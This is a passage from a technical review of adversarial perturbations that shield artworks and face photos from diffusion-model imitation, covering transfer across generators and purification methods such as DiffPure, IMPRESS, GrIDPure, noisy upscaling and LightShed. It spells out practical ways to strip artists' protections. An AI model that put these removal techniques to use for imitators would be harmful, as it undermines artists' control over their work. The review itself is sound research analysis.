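*An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) reports equally high transfer for a method called HAAD. The denoiser in these versions is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input in stages, processes it in a middle block and enlarges it again. Researchers call the middle block's features the h-space, and earlier work found that directions in it correspond to meaningful changes, such as changes to a person's face. HAAD alternates between training only the middle block on the picture and perturbing the picture to raise the denoising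 loss. A variant, HAAD-KV, trains only the 5 million weights in the block that link the picture to the prompt.

Xu and colleagues computed HAAD perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and tested each set on all three versions, using LoRA. Their quality score, on which higher values mean worse images, was 19 to 21 without protection and 27 to 31 with it. Perturbations did not consistently work better on the version they were computed on. Protection was modest at the perturbation budget of 4/255. On paintings, HAAD-KV lowered the similarity between imitations and originals from 64.5 to 58.3, while ACE lowered it to 58.7.

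Transfer between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 is a weak test because they share an image encoder, the part most protections depend on.

### A new encoder or a new architecture

SEAL, a method for protecting photographs of faces, shows what happens when the encoder changes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Location Matters*, designed it to exploit a detail of the image encoder. For each number in the latent, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program then draws the latent at random:

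z = μ + σ · n

where n is a random number from the standard normal distribution. SEAL perturbs the photo to make the variances σ² as large as possible, so that the imitator trains on noisy latents. It changes only 5% of the pixels, by at most 5% of the brightness range, and searches for the pixels where a change has the most effect. This search is essential. With randomly placed pixels, the generated faces' similarity to the real person was 0.68, compared with 0.07 for SEAL.

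Yang and colleagues computed the perturbations on the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and then changed either the generator or the personalization method:

| Generator and method | Images with no detectable face | Similarity to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, DreamBooth (surrogate) | 97% | 0.07 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamBooth | 99% | 0.03 |
| SDXL, DreamBooth | 69% | 0.56 |
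| Stable Diffusion 2.1, LoRA | 67% | 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, textual inversion | 91% | 0.03 |

SDXL has a retrained encoder. A face was still missing from 69% of its images, but the faces that appeared had a similarity of 0.56, not far below the roughly 0.7 that DreamBooth reached from unprotected photos on the surrogate. Yang and colleagues say that the model never faithfully reproduces the person's identity, but these figures suggest that an imitator could generate a batch of images and keep the ones that worked. The Glaze paper reported much better protection with mismatched encoders, but its participants also counted poor-quality imitations as successes for the protection.

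Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX family replace the U-Net with a transformer. Xu and colleagues tested HAAD perturbations made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Stable Diffusion 3. They show a few results, with distorted eyes in the faces and a changed style in the paintings, but give no measurements and call the test inconclusive.

Zhao and colleagues gave their protected pictures to five other editors: Seedream, Qwen-Image, Step1X-Edit, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro. All five edited them about as well as unprotected pictures, though this evidence also consists of examples, not success rates. They then recomputed PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist on Step1X-Edit itself, a transformer, and its edits became severely distorted, with FIDs of 118 to 126. Transformers are therefore vulnerable to such perturbations, and the earlier ones failed because they were computed on the wrong surrogate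 model.

Failed transfer harms a protection more than it harms an attack on a classifier. A perturbed picture that doesn't fool a second classifier can still fool the first. But if a generator resists the perturbation, the imitator can use it to make a clean copy of the picture, then use that copy with any model, including the surrogate the artist used to compute the perturbation.

To test whether protection holds up against a different model, Zhao and colleagues built EditorClean from FLUX.1 Fill, a transformer with 12 billion weights. They trained it to redraw noisy pictures without the noise, without using any protected pictures. They used textual inversion to copy three painters' styles on Stable Diffusion and classified the results by genre with CLIP. CLIP identified the right genre in 99.7% of the imitations made from unprotected paintings, 0.7% of those made from paintings protected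 with Mist, and 99.3% of those made from Mist-protected paintings that had first gone through EditorClean. The change of architecture may not explain the whole effect, since EditorClean also adds noise to each picture before redrawing it.

### Another method of copying

An imitator can also keep the generator and change the method. In the SEAL tests, about the same share of images had no face with LoRA as with SDXL, but with LoRA the faces that did appear looked much less like the person. SEAL has no effect on IP-Adapter FaceID, which uses a separate network to pass facial features to the generator, so the photo doesn't have to go through the encoder that SEAL disrupts. Similar adapters accept any picture as a prompt, so style protections probably have the same gap. Hönig and colleagues found that even a different fine-tuning script weakened Glaze.

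*VOID* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 protections at a budget of 8/255 against three personalization methods and three editing methods. ACE had an average FID of 146 against personalization but only 48 against editing, and Glaze had 139 and 49. Smooth, which was designed against editing, showed the reverse pattern, with 66 against personalization and 161 against editing. An average over all six methods is therefore a poor guide to whether a tool suits an artist who mainly fears fine-tuning.

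### VOID's diagnosis

Qiu and colleagues argue that existing protections fail because the generator weakens the perturbation in two places. One is the encoder. They measured its sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

holds for all pairs of inputs. If K is below 1, the function shrinks every change. For five encoders, from Stable Diffusion 1 to 3 and SDXL, the constant averaged about 0.8 for the mean μ and 6.5 for the standard deviation σ. A protection that moves a picture's latent towards that of another picture works mainly through μ, the less sensitive output.

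The noise that the program adds before denoising also weakens the perturbation. At noise level 700 of 1,000, a common setting for strong edits, the perturbation in the noisy latent is about a fifth of its original size. The denoiser then produces a natural-looking picture that still shows the artist's subject.

The diagnosis fits the weak results against editing, but neither part of it is conclusive. Xue and colleagues had found that a perturbation can be about ten times as large in the latent as in the pixels, which seems to contradict a constant below 1. The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict. A latent has 1/48 as many numbers as the picture, so a change that is ten times as large per number is 10/√48, or about 1.4, times as long as a vector. The added noise can't be the whole explanation either, because the formula shrinks the picture's own latent by the same factor as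 the perturbation. The denoiser must also restore the picture better than it preserves the perturbation.

### VOID's two losses

VOID doesn't steer the latent towards a target. Like SEAL, it makes the latent noisier, by maximizing the sum of the standard deviations:

A = Σᵢ σᵢ(x + δ)

Its other loss concerns guidance, the mechanism that makes a generator follow its prompt. At each step, the program runs the denoiser with the prompt c and without it, takes the difference

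Δ = ê(zₜ, t, c) − ê(zₜ, t, no prompt)

and adds a multiple of Δ to the estimate made without the prompt. VOID makes the entries of Δ as uniform as possible by minimizing

B = the average over t and e of the standard deviation of Δ's entries

The full problem is to maximize 10·A − B within the budget. Since the artist can't know the imitator's prompt, a captioning program supplies c. Qiu and colleagues say that B does more than shrink Δ, but they also report that the entries of Δ average close to zero, so their standard deviation nearly equals their typical size.

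VOID hides its perturbation by changing only the half of the pixels where a model of human vision predicts that people will notice changes least. Protecting a picture takes 1,000 steps, or about four minutes on an A100. Its average LPIPS was 0.096, the lowest in the comparison but nearly twice Glaze's default budget of 0.05.

Most of the effect comes from A, which alone gave an average FID of 366. Adding B lowered the average to 350 but improved transfer to two other models, raising the FID from 366 to 385 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 370 to 398 on LCM, a distilled model. Restricting the pixels and choosing the best perturbation across noise levels brought the average to 344 and reduced LPIPS from 0.180 to 0.097.

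### How VOID compares with other protections

The main comparison covered five sets of pictures, including paintings from WikiArt. A higher FID or a lower CLIP-I means better protection.

| Protection | FID, all tests | Paintings, full fine-tuning: FID | CLIP-I | Paintings, LoRA: FID | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOID | 365 | 403 | 0.55 | 408 | 0.59 |
| Smooth | 113 | 120 | 0.72 | 43 | 0.83 |
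| ACE | 97 | 255 | 0.56 | 248 | 0.64 |
| Mist | 96 | 231 | 0.56 | 235 | 0.65 |
| Nightshade | 95 | 233 | 0.56 | 227 | 0.67 |
| Glaze | 94 | 221 | 0.56 | 228 | 0.66 |
| Random noise | 14 | 27 | 0.86 | 21 | 0.88 |

Across all tests, VOID's FID was more than three times that of the next-best method. Its lead was much smaller for fine-tuning on paintings, the use that matters most to artists. Measured by CLIP-I, VOID was about level with ACE, Mist, Nightshade and Glaze under full fine-tuning and moderately ahead under LoRA.

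The settings also favoured VOID, because Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned only at noise levels from 300 to 1,000 and left out the low levels, where a faint perturbation has the most influence. They chose this range as a hard test of whether protection lasts, but ordinary training uses all levels. The Glaze results are especially uncertain, because the tool's code is secret and a version run at 8/255 is presumably a reconstruction.

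Fine-tuning a model on protected pictures mainly degraded its images of the protected subject. The FID for that subject rose from 24 to 415, while the FID for related subjects rose from 20 to 37 and the FID for unrelated subjects didn't change.

VOID transferred well to three other models related to its surrogate, Stable Diffusion 1.5. For LoRA trained on photographs of objects, the FID was 384 on the surrogate, 352 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 445 on DreamShaper and 498 on LCM. Qiu and colleagues describe these models as differing in their text encoders, community fine-tuning and distillation, none of which concerns the image encoder.

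The effect was much weaker on transformers. On the same set of photographs, VOID's FID for edits was about 300 to 320 on the surrogate, 105 on FLUX.1 Kontext and 87 on FLUX.2 Klein. ACE scored 12 and 7 on the two FLUX models, about the same as random noise. With VOID, the FLUX edits had strong colour shifts and distortions but did not turn into noise, and Qiu and colleagues consider them unusable. They tested edits, so the result doesn't show what FLUX would learn if someone fine-tuned it on protected art.

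### Countermeasures against VOID

VOID resisted most of the processing that Qiu and colleagues tried. With full fine-tuning, its FID was 417 on unprocessed pictures and between 245 and 313 after added noise, smoothing, JPEG compression, upscaling or one of two purification methods. DiffShortcut, a countermeasure that changes the imitator's procedure, lowered VOID's FID to 163 and ACE's to 88. Noisy latents alone don't explain VOID's resistance. SEAL also relies on them, but mild JPEG compression almost completely undid SEAL's protection, raising the similarity of the generated faces from 0.09 to 0.66.

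In the strongest test, the imitator retrained the encoder, denoiser and decoder together so that editing a protected picture would reproduce it. This took about two hours and 79 GB of memory on one A100. The edits had an FID of 247 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 199 on version 2.1. Adding a penalty meant to undo the change in σ lowered the scores to 219 and 176, but Qiu and colleagues report that the edits were still badly blurred.

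Since z = μ + σ · n, an imitator could try to counter the protection much more easily by using μ as the latent and leaving out the random term, σ · n. The published tests don't include this countermeasure. Some protection might remain because the perturbation may also change μ, but the variance loss, which provides most of the protection, would lose its direct effect.

### What these scores show about style

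A high FID doesn't mean that an artist's style is gone. In Zhao and colleagues' test with the three painters, imitations made from unprotected paintings had an FID of 301, yet CLIP identified the right genre for nearly all of them. When the unprotected paintings first went through GridPure, a purification program, the FID of the imitations rose to 393, but CLIP still identified the right genre for 94.3%.

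An FID of 300 therefore accompanied successful imitation in one study and collapse in the other. The studies apparently used different reference images. In the VOID tests, pictures with random noise scored as low as 1, which suggests that Qiu and colleagues compared the results with images generated from unprotected pictures rather than with the originals.

On FLUX, where recognizable pictures remain, an FID of 105 isn't enough to tell whether the style survived. This matters less on Stable Diffusion, where the examples look like noise and can't contain much style. People could judge whether the style survived on FLUX, but Qiu and colleagues ran no study with people. All the VOID figures given here come from its own developers. Xu and colleagues did run a user study of HAAD, but they asked participants how visible the perturbation was, not how good the imitations were.

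### Why generators share less than classifiers

Classifiers trained on similar data rely on similar patterns, and they all have to give the same answer to the same picture. Two image encoders, however, can turn one picture into very different latents, as long as each has a matching decoder. If the latents differed only by a rotation, a pixel perturbation would still transfer, as it did between the rotated networks that Gupta and colleagues described. The drop on SDXL and on transformers therefore suggests that the encoders respond to different details in the pixels, or that the denoisers handle the resulting latents differently.

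A protection's target probably also affects how well it transfers. A perturbation made for one classifier often causes a wrong label on another, but rarely the chosen one. Glaze needs the encoder to produce a particular latent, and ACE needs the denoiser to make a particular error. VOID only needs a noisier latent, and σ was more sensitive than μ in all five encoders that Qiu and colleagues measured. This may be why VOID had some effect on FLUX while ACE had almost none, although the experiments don't isolate the cause.

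Computing a perturbation on more surrogate models can help it transfer. Computing VOID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 together raised its FID for edits on DreamShaper and LCM from 307 to 363. But those models belong to the same family, and perturbations computed on ensembles of convolutional classifiers rarely made transformers output a chosen label. To protect a picture against a transformer, an artist would probably need to include a transformer among the surrogates. That would take much more computing power, since FLUX.1 Fill has about 14 times as many weights as the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

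## Removing perturbations by adding noise and regenerating the image

An imitator may be able to get around a protection without switching generators, by cleaning the protected pictures before training on them. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a cleaning method called DiffPure as a defence for classifiers. The classifier's owner purifies every incoming picture in case an attacker has perturbed it. With protected art, the imitator does the purifying, which removes the artist's perturbation.

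DiffPure has two steps. It first adds random noise to the perturbed picture x′, using the same formula as in the training of a diffusion model, but with pixels instead of latents:

xₜ = √aₜ · x′ + √(1 − aₜ) · e

The method adds noise to the perturbed image, then uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures to remove the noise in many small steps. It does not require knowing how the perturbation was computed or for which model.

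Diffusion models usually use pixel values from −1 to 1, so a perturbation of 8/255 of the range is 2 × 8/255, or about 0.063. With aₜ = 0.9, the formula multiplies the picture and the perturbation by √0.9, or about 0.95, which reduces the perturbation to about 0.06 per pixel value. The noise has a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32, which is about five times as large.

### Why noise alone may not be enough

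The noise hides the perturbation in any single pixel, but in the linear classifier with 150,528 equal-sized weights, the perturbation adds up over the pixels while the noise mostly cancels out. The perturbation changes the classifier's output by 150,528 × 0.06 times the size of one weight, and the noise typically changes it by √150,528 × 0.32 times that size, so the perturbation's effect is about 73 times as large. To make the two equal, aₜ would have to fall to about 0.002, which would leave the picture with only 4% of its contrast.

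Real networks aren't linear, so noise can disturb a perturbation more than it does in the linear example. Nie and colleagues also prove that perturbed and clean pictures, as two groups, become harder to tell apart with every increase in the noise added to both. The theorem doesn't give the rate of this change, which the linear example suggests can be slow.

The second step, regenerating the image, therefore has to remove much of the perturbation. At each noise level, the diffusion model makes the picture more like those it was trained on. It restores the outline of a tree, which is common in those pictures, but is unlikely to restore the faint pattern of a perturbation, which is rare in them.

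### What regeneration adds and destroys

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases what the picture shows. Nie and colleagues also calculated a limit on the damage. If the model's estimates stay bounded, the distance between the purified picture and the clean original is, with high probability, at most

‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(1/aₜ − 1) + C₂ · ln(1/aₜ)

where C₁ and C₂ don't depend on the noise level. The last two terms grow as the noise increases. The first is the length of the perturbation itself, and it never shrinks. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that purification brings a picture any closer to the original.

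In practice, purification moves a perturbed image further from the clean original. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, perturbed CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255 and then purified them. Purification increased the average distance from the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64 and reduced structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, from 0.965 to 0.796.

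Purification can still remove the perturbation's effect because the result depends mostly on the diffusion model's random numbers. These accounted for about 170 times as much variance as small differences between the input images did. When Liu and Wei used the same random numbers for many slightly different versions of an image, the spread between the versions shrank to about a quarter. A clean picture and its protected copy therefore come out nearly the same, but with new fine detail that neither had. The new detail hardly matters to a classifier's owner, who only needs the right label, but it matters more to an imitator, who needs the brushwork, which is partly fine detail.

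Purification also shrinks some changes more than others. Liu and Wei found that diffusion models reduce changes that make a picture look unnatural, but largely preserve changes that turn it into another natural picture. A protection made of realistic brushstrokes in another style might therefore survive purification better, though people would probably also notice it more easily.

DiffPure's measured robustness has fallen since 2022. Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design that used no extra data. According to Liu and Wei, two later evaluations with better attacks put DiffPure's figure at about 46%, and a third, which removed the uncertainty about the random numbers, put it at 16.8%. These results are of little help to artists, because the attackers knew the purifier and could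 compute their perturbations for it, whereas an artist has to post the picture before the imitator picks a purifier.

### IMPRESS and the Glaze team's first reply

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, took a different approach, which exploits a side effect of protections like Glaze. When a latent diffusion model encodes an ordinary picture and decodes it again, nearly the same picture comes back. A picture protected with Glaze has a latent that belongs to another style, so the decoded version visibly drifts towards that style. Their program looks for a picture x without this mismatch:

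minimize ‖x − D(E(x))‖² + α · max( LPIPS(x, x′) − p, 0 )

where x′ is the protected picture, E is the encoder and D is the decoder. The first term is small if x comes back unchanged. The second keeps x looking like the protected picture, which already looks like the original. The method regenerates nothing. It adds a second perturbation that is supposed to cancel the first.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on paintings by historical artists and used CLIP to sort the resulting imitations into 39 genres. The right genre was among CLIP's top three predictions for 90.8% of the imitations made from unprotected paintings, 42.5% of those made from paintings protected with a reconstruction of Glaze, and 87.0% of those made from purified paintings. With a second classifier, itself a diffusion model, the figures were 95.4%, 42.9% and 82.3%. When the researchers only added noise to the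 protected paintings, the second classifier's figure was 40.9%, so noise alone didn't help.

They also tried to make Glaze withstand the method by adding the mismatch to the quantities that Glaze minimizes. After purification, CLIP still recognized the genre 81.9% of the time. When they gave the new term a very large weight, CLIP recognized the genre 77.1% of the time even without purification, so the protection had mostly stopped working. Protecting a picture probably conflicts with reducing the mismatch, because Glaze works by giving the picture the latent of a different-looking one, which causes the mismatch.

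The makers of Glaze ran the published IMPRESS code and disputed the result in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that the original tests used artists such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the base model had already learned. When they tried the method on work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, the imitations had many visible flaws. So did imitations of two 19th-century painters with smooth surfaces, Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin. The method also blurred pictures that had never been protected.

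Shan and colleagues' last objection is that CLIP can score a useless imitation as a success, because a badly damaged cubist painting still counts as cubism. The objection is sound, but it also weakens the Glaze paper's own CLIP results. They say they stopped using the measure in October 2023. Their case against the method itself rests on example images, with no user study. They also ask whether removing Glaze could violate section 1201 of US copyright law, which prohibits circumventing technical protections, but leave the question open.

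### GrIDPure: many light passes instead of a heavy one

In *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) tried DiffPure on protected art. Adding a little noise left some of the perturbation in place, but adding more changed the lines and dots of detailed works. The diffusion model they used as a purifier also produced smaller images than Stable Diffusion needs for training.

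GrIDPure cuts the image into overlapping tiles, adds a little noise to each tile, and regenerates it. It averages the tiles where they overlap, blends the result with the image from before that pass, and repeats the process several times. The perturbation is mostly high-frequency noise, which repeated light passes can gradually remove without changing the larger shapes.

Pictures purified with GrIDPure had an SSIM of about 0.92 with the clean originals, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for DiffPure. The benefit to the imitator was smaller. For paintings protected with Glaze, the FID of the imitations was 195 with GrIDPure and 201 to 203 with DiffPure, and a CLIP-based score for image quality was 0.80 compared with 0.73 to 0.74, though neither metric measures style. Zhao and colleagues warn that purification can strip the texture from oil paintings because it is mixed up with the perturbation, and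 they consider the method better suited to photos and modern styles.

Ordinary image processing alone removed much of the protection. Fine-tuning on faces protected with AdvDM gave an FID of 425, which fell to 130 after JPEG compression and 119 after blurring. Recomputing the protection while randomly blurring and recolouring the picture, a standard way to make perturbations more durable, raised the FID only to 137 after compression and 126 after blurring.

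They also computed a protection through DiffPure, so that the perturbation would account for the purifier. This protection was weaker than the ordinary one before purification and still failed after it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a generator is harder to disrupt in this way than a classifier, because the perturbation has to shift everything the generator learns from the picture rather than just change a label.

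### Hönig and colleagues' experiment

All of these results rest on automatic scores or selected examples, but Hönig and colleagues had people judge the imitations. They tested three protections: Glaze 1.1.1 at its highest setting, the encoder version of Mist, and Anti-DreamBooth. The ten artists were five historical ones, including Albrecht Dürer, Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper, and five living ones from the portfolio site ArtStation. After checking that Stable Diffusion 2.1 couldn't copy the living artists from a prompt alone, the researchers fine-tuned it on each artist's pictures with an ordinary, freely available script.

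They compared training directly on the protected pictures with four ways of removing the protection:

- Adding noise to the pictures before training.
- DiffPure, with SDXL as the purifier.
- IMPRESS++, which adds noise, applies a modified form of IMPRESS, steers the generator away from the damaged look and cleans up the finished images.
- Noisy upscaling, which adds noise and then runs an upscaler, a diffusion model that enlarges a picture and fills in detail.

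The last method slightly changes one that the Glaze paper had tested and found ineffective, in which the imitator compresses a picture as a JPEG and then upscales it. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the flaws left by the compression. The upscaler is good at removing noise because its developers trained it on noisy pictures, so the new method adds noise instead of compressing the picture. Upscaling alone preserves most of the perturbation, and noise alone only covers it, but adding noise and then upscaling left neither the perturbation nor the noise visible.

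For each artist and method, the model generated images for ten prompts, such as "a shoe" and "an astronaut riding a horse". Five people compared each image with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. The table shows how often they preferred the image from the model trained on protected art, so 50% means the protection made no difference.

| Treatment of the protected art | Glaze, quality | Glaze, style | Mist, quality | Mist, style | Anti-DreamBooth, quality | Anti-DreamBooth, style |
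|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| Noise only | 29.6% | 35.4% | 21.0% | 35.4% | 20.6% | 31.2% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% | 27.8% | 37.4% | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.6% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% | 37.6% | 35.8% | 37.4% | 26.6% | 31.0% |
| Noisy upscaling | 39.4% | 41.6% | 42.8% | 44.2% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Best of the four | 56.6% | 51.2% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 56.6% | 52.4% |

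Noisy upscaling worked best. Its median score across artists, averaged over quality and style, was above 40% for every tool. Adding noise alone helped much less, as the linear example would suggest. DiffPure also regenerates the picture with a diffusion model, but it did worse than noisy upscaling.

The selection method inflates the scores in the last row. For each image, the researchers picked whichever of the four methods had received the most votes, then counted those same votes. If all four methods were exactly as good as training on unprotected art and every vote were a coin toss, picking the best of four would give about 72%. Scores of 51% to 62% therefore don't show that the imitations were as good as those from unprotected art, let alone better. An imitator can try several methods and keep the best result, but the table doesn't show how much that helps.

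Glaze was the weakest of the three tools when the imitator did nothing to remove the protection. Images from Glaze-protected art won about 30% of the style comparisons with images from unprotected art. The Glaze paper's results imply at most 10%, because an imitation from protected art can win only if it succeeds, which happened about 6% of the time, or if the imitation from unprotected art fails, which happened about 4% of the time. The difference probably comes from the fine-tuning script. The script that the Glaze team shared on request used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of the version 2.1 named in the paper, and it copied styles worse even from unprotected pictures.

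Across the three tools, noisy upscaling scored about the same for historical artists (42.2%) as for living ones (43.5%), contrary to the objection that purification only works for famous painters. For Glaze alone, the averages were 43.0% for historical artists and 38.0% for living ones. That difference is in the direction the Glaze team had claimed, but it is small and could easily be chance, with only five artists in each group.

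The newer versions Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2 came out after the user study, so Hönig and colleagues tested them less thoroughly. They tried noisy upscaling on the work of one cartoon artist, Stas Voloshin, and did their own comparison of the images. The newer perturbations were more visible, but the imitations still looked close to the artist's style.

The study's main limitation is that the voters weren't artists. They had to answer at least 80% of the control questions correctly, but those questions tested whether they could spot added noise or a missing style, not whether they could recognize a skilled forgery. A few artists confirmed that the methods worked on their own styles, but there were too few of them for a statistical result. Ten artists is also a small sample. With 50 votes for each artist on a question, a score of 40% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points if the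 votes were independent. The averages in the table are more reliable because each is based on 500 votes.

### What the Glaze team answered

In a note on the tool's website, Glaze's makers confirm that noisy upscaling did much to remove the protection of version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. They object on technical grounds that it also removes the artist's style. They say that so much noise forces the upscaler to replace many of the picture's pixels with guesses, which they compare to firing many small pellets at a picture and filling in the holes. Removing more of the perturbation therefore also removes more of the original detail.

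They report that regeneration damages textured art, faces and high-contrast pictures most. Smooth pictures in flat colours lose little, so their protection is easiest to remove, especially in styles that the base model already knows, such as anime. The same team had found that smooth surfaces were the hardest to restore with IMPRESS. The two findings are compatible because leftover flaws are easy to see on a smooth surface, but a diffusion model can easily redraw the whole surface. An imitator could choose the method that suits the artwork.

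Liu and Wei's measurements support the general point that regeneration replaces fine detail, but people may not notice the loss. Hönig and colleagues showed voters unprotected originals next to the same pictures after noisy upscaling. The voters preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. The test covered only two pictures by each of six artists, so it can't rule out serious damage to heavily textured work. It also doesn't explain why Glaze-protected art scored about 40% rather than 50% after noisy upscaling. Some of the protection may have survived, or the picture may have lost some of its style.

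The team's first tests used their own version of the upscaling method. They added new results after receiving the researchers' code, and acknowledged that this code produced better images than their version had.

Glaze's makers also released Glaze 2.1, which adds what they call "short term tweaks" against noisy upscaling, and announced plans for a stronger update. The evidence for 2.1 on the website consists of sample images of detailed photographs, highly textured art and smoother art. There is no user study comparable to the one that tested version 1.1.1, so how well 2.1 resists purification is uncertain. The Glaze team and Hönig and colleagues also disagree about whether anyone should release imperfect tools.

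### Face protections after purification

*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) reported similar results for photographs of faces. It tested Anti-DreamBooth and three methods derived from it. SimAC chooses better noise levels, DisDiff disrupts the link between the prompt and the image, and HF-ADB puts stronger perturbations into the finest detail, where they should be harder to remove. The conditions favoured the protections because they were computed with full knowledge of the imitator's base model and training prompt.

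Before training with DreamBooth, the researchers purified the photos with DiffPure, GrIDPure, or a pair of ordinary filters that smooth a picture while keeping its edges sharp. Anyone can run these filters without a neural network. The table gives the results for a portrait prompt. The first number in each cell is the share of generated images with no detectable face, and the second is the similarity of the remaining faces to the real person. Without protection, these were 13% and 0.44.

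| Protection | Not purified | Ordinary filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 90%, 0.19 | 30%, 0.31 | 30%, 0.50 | 20%, 0.41 |
| SimAC | 100%, no faces | 13%, 0.45 | 23%, 0.48 | 30%, 0.44 |
| DisDiff | 87%, 0.21 | 17%, 0.47 | 23%, 0.45 | 13%, 0.48 |
| HF-ADB | 13%, 0.45 | 10%, 0.43 | 17%, 0.45 | 26%, 0.44 |

Even the ordinary filters removed nearly all of SimAC's effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the protections survives purification. This is slightly too strong for Anti-DreamBooth with ordinary filters, because the faces that appeared still looked less like the person than faces from unprotected photos did. The other differences are too small to interpret, since each figure comes from 30 images of one person, making 13% only 4 images and 30% only 9. The researchers repeated the SimAC test on a second person and report the same pattern.

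The HF-ADB perturbations were harder to remove, as intended, but they gave no protection even before purification, so Chen and colleagues combined them with SimAC. For a simpler prompt, a detector found no face in 87% of the images before purification. After purification with DiffPure, it found a face in every image, with a similarity of 0.66.

In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) present AntiPure, a perturbation designed primarily to survive purification and still distort what a model learns afterwards. They report that it caused more distortion than other protections when the imitator purified the pictures before training, and changed the pictures less visibly. They tested AntiPure against representative purification settings and describe it as a stress test for purification.

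## Removal by trained detectors and by general image editors

Adding noise to a picture and regenerating it requires no knowledge of how the artist protected it. An imitator who can run the protection tool can take a more direct approach by downloading public artworks, protecting each one and keeping both versions. Subtracting the original from the protected copy gives the exact perturbation. A network trained on enough of these pairs can learn to estimate the perturbation in a picture whose original it has never seen.

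Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used such pairs to make face recognition work despite Fawkes and LowKey. Keeping a tool's code secret, as the makers of Glaze do, doesn't prevent such training, because it needs only the tool's output. *GLEAN* (2024) trained a network to remove the perturbations of Glaze 2.1, the version with extra resistance to noisy upscaling, and reports promising results.

### LightShed

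Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained one system on the output of several tools. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how it processes a picture x′:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and expands it again, suppresses the picture's content and outputs an estimate d of the perturbation.
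2. The program calculates the Shannon entropy of the estimate. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program treats the picture as protected.
3. It subtracts the estimate, which gives the cleaned picture x′ − d.

Shannon entropy measures how varied a set of values is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of entries with the value i. A blank estimate has an entropy of 0 bits, while one spread evenly over the 17 whole numbers from −8 to 8 has about 4.1 bits. The threshold therefore works if the autoencoder outputs almost nothing for an unprotected picture.

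LightShed detected 99.98% of the pictures protected with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Going by the ratio in the Nightshade paper, corrupting a concept that has 240,000 clean pictures would take about 4,800 poisoned ones. A company that filtered its training data with LightShed would miss about one of them. Unlike a filter that discards the pictures with the highest training loss, LightShed would also remove hardly any clean ones. These estimates assume that pictures from the web resemble those in the test. Martin and colleagues say that LightShed also works on pictures that were moderately processed after being protected.

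LightShed's 99.98% figure applies only to Nightshade. Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed is also effective against Glaze and other tools, and that a single model can recognize several kinds of perturbation. In a study of how well general image editors remove protections, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) later tested a version of LightShed trained on Nightshade, Glaze, Mist and MetaCloak. Recognizing a tool that wasn't in the training data is harder, and one of the detectors for protected faces missed most photos from such a tool. But an imitator seldom needs a detector to do this, because they can use a new public tool to make training pairs for it.

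The researchers share LightShed's code only on request and only for research. According to the LightShed website, people have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times, so anyone building a similar detector can easily get the tools to train it on.

### Why the perturbations are recognizable

To find out what LightShed responds to, Martin and colleagues ran it unchanged on four versions of nine artworks in different styles: the original, one with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with Nightshade followed by Glaze. In the network's internal embeddings, the pictures grouped mainly by content, and protection caused only small differences within each group. LightShed therefore detects a finer pattern that the tools add to each picture, rather than finding protected pictures in a separate region far from ordinary ones.

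This pattern depends on the picture. Martin and colleagues split the perturbations into spatial frequencies, which range from broad gradients to pixel-sized detail and can run in any direction. Random noise spreads over all frequencies and directions, but Glaze and Nightshade put most of their changes along the directions that already dominated the artwork. A network that sees the artwork can therefore predict much about how the perturbation will look.

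Applying both Glaze and Nightshade made the perturbation easier to detect. This is a drawback for artists who want both kinds of protection, because Nightshade's user guide advises them to apply Nightshade first and then Glaze. The finding comes from nine artworks and one detector, so another detector might respond differently.

Foerster explained the regularity in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*. She said the perturbation looks different on every image, but "it's still the same process that is applied." According to the article, perturbations would have to be far more random to resist LightShed, which could make the picture unrecognizable.

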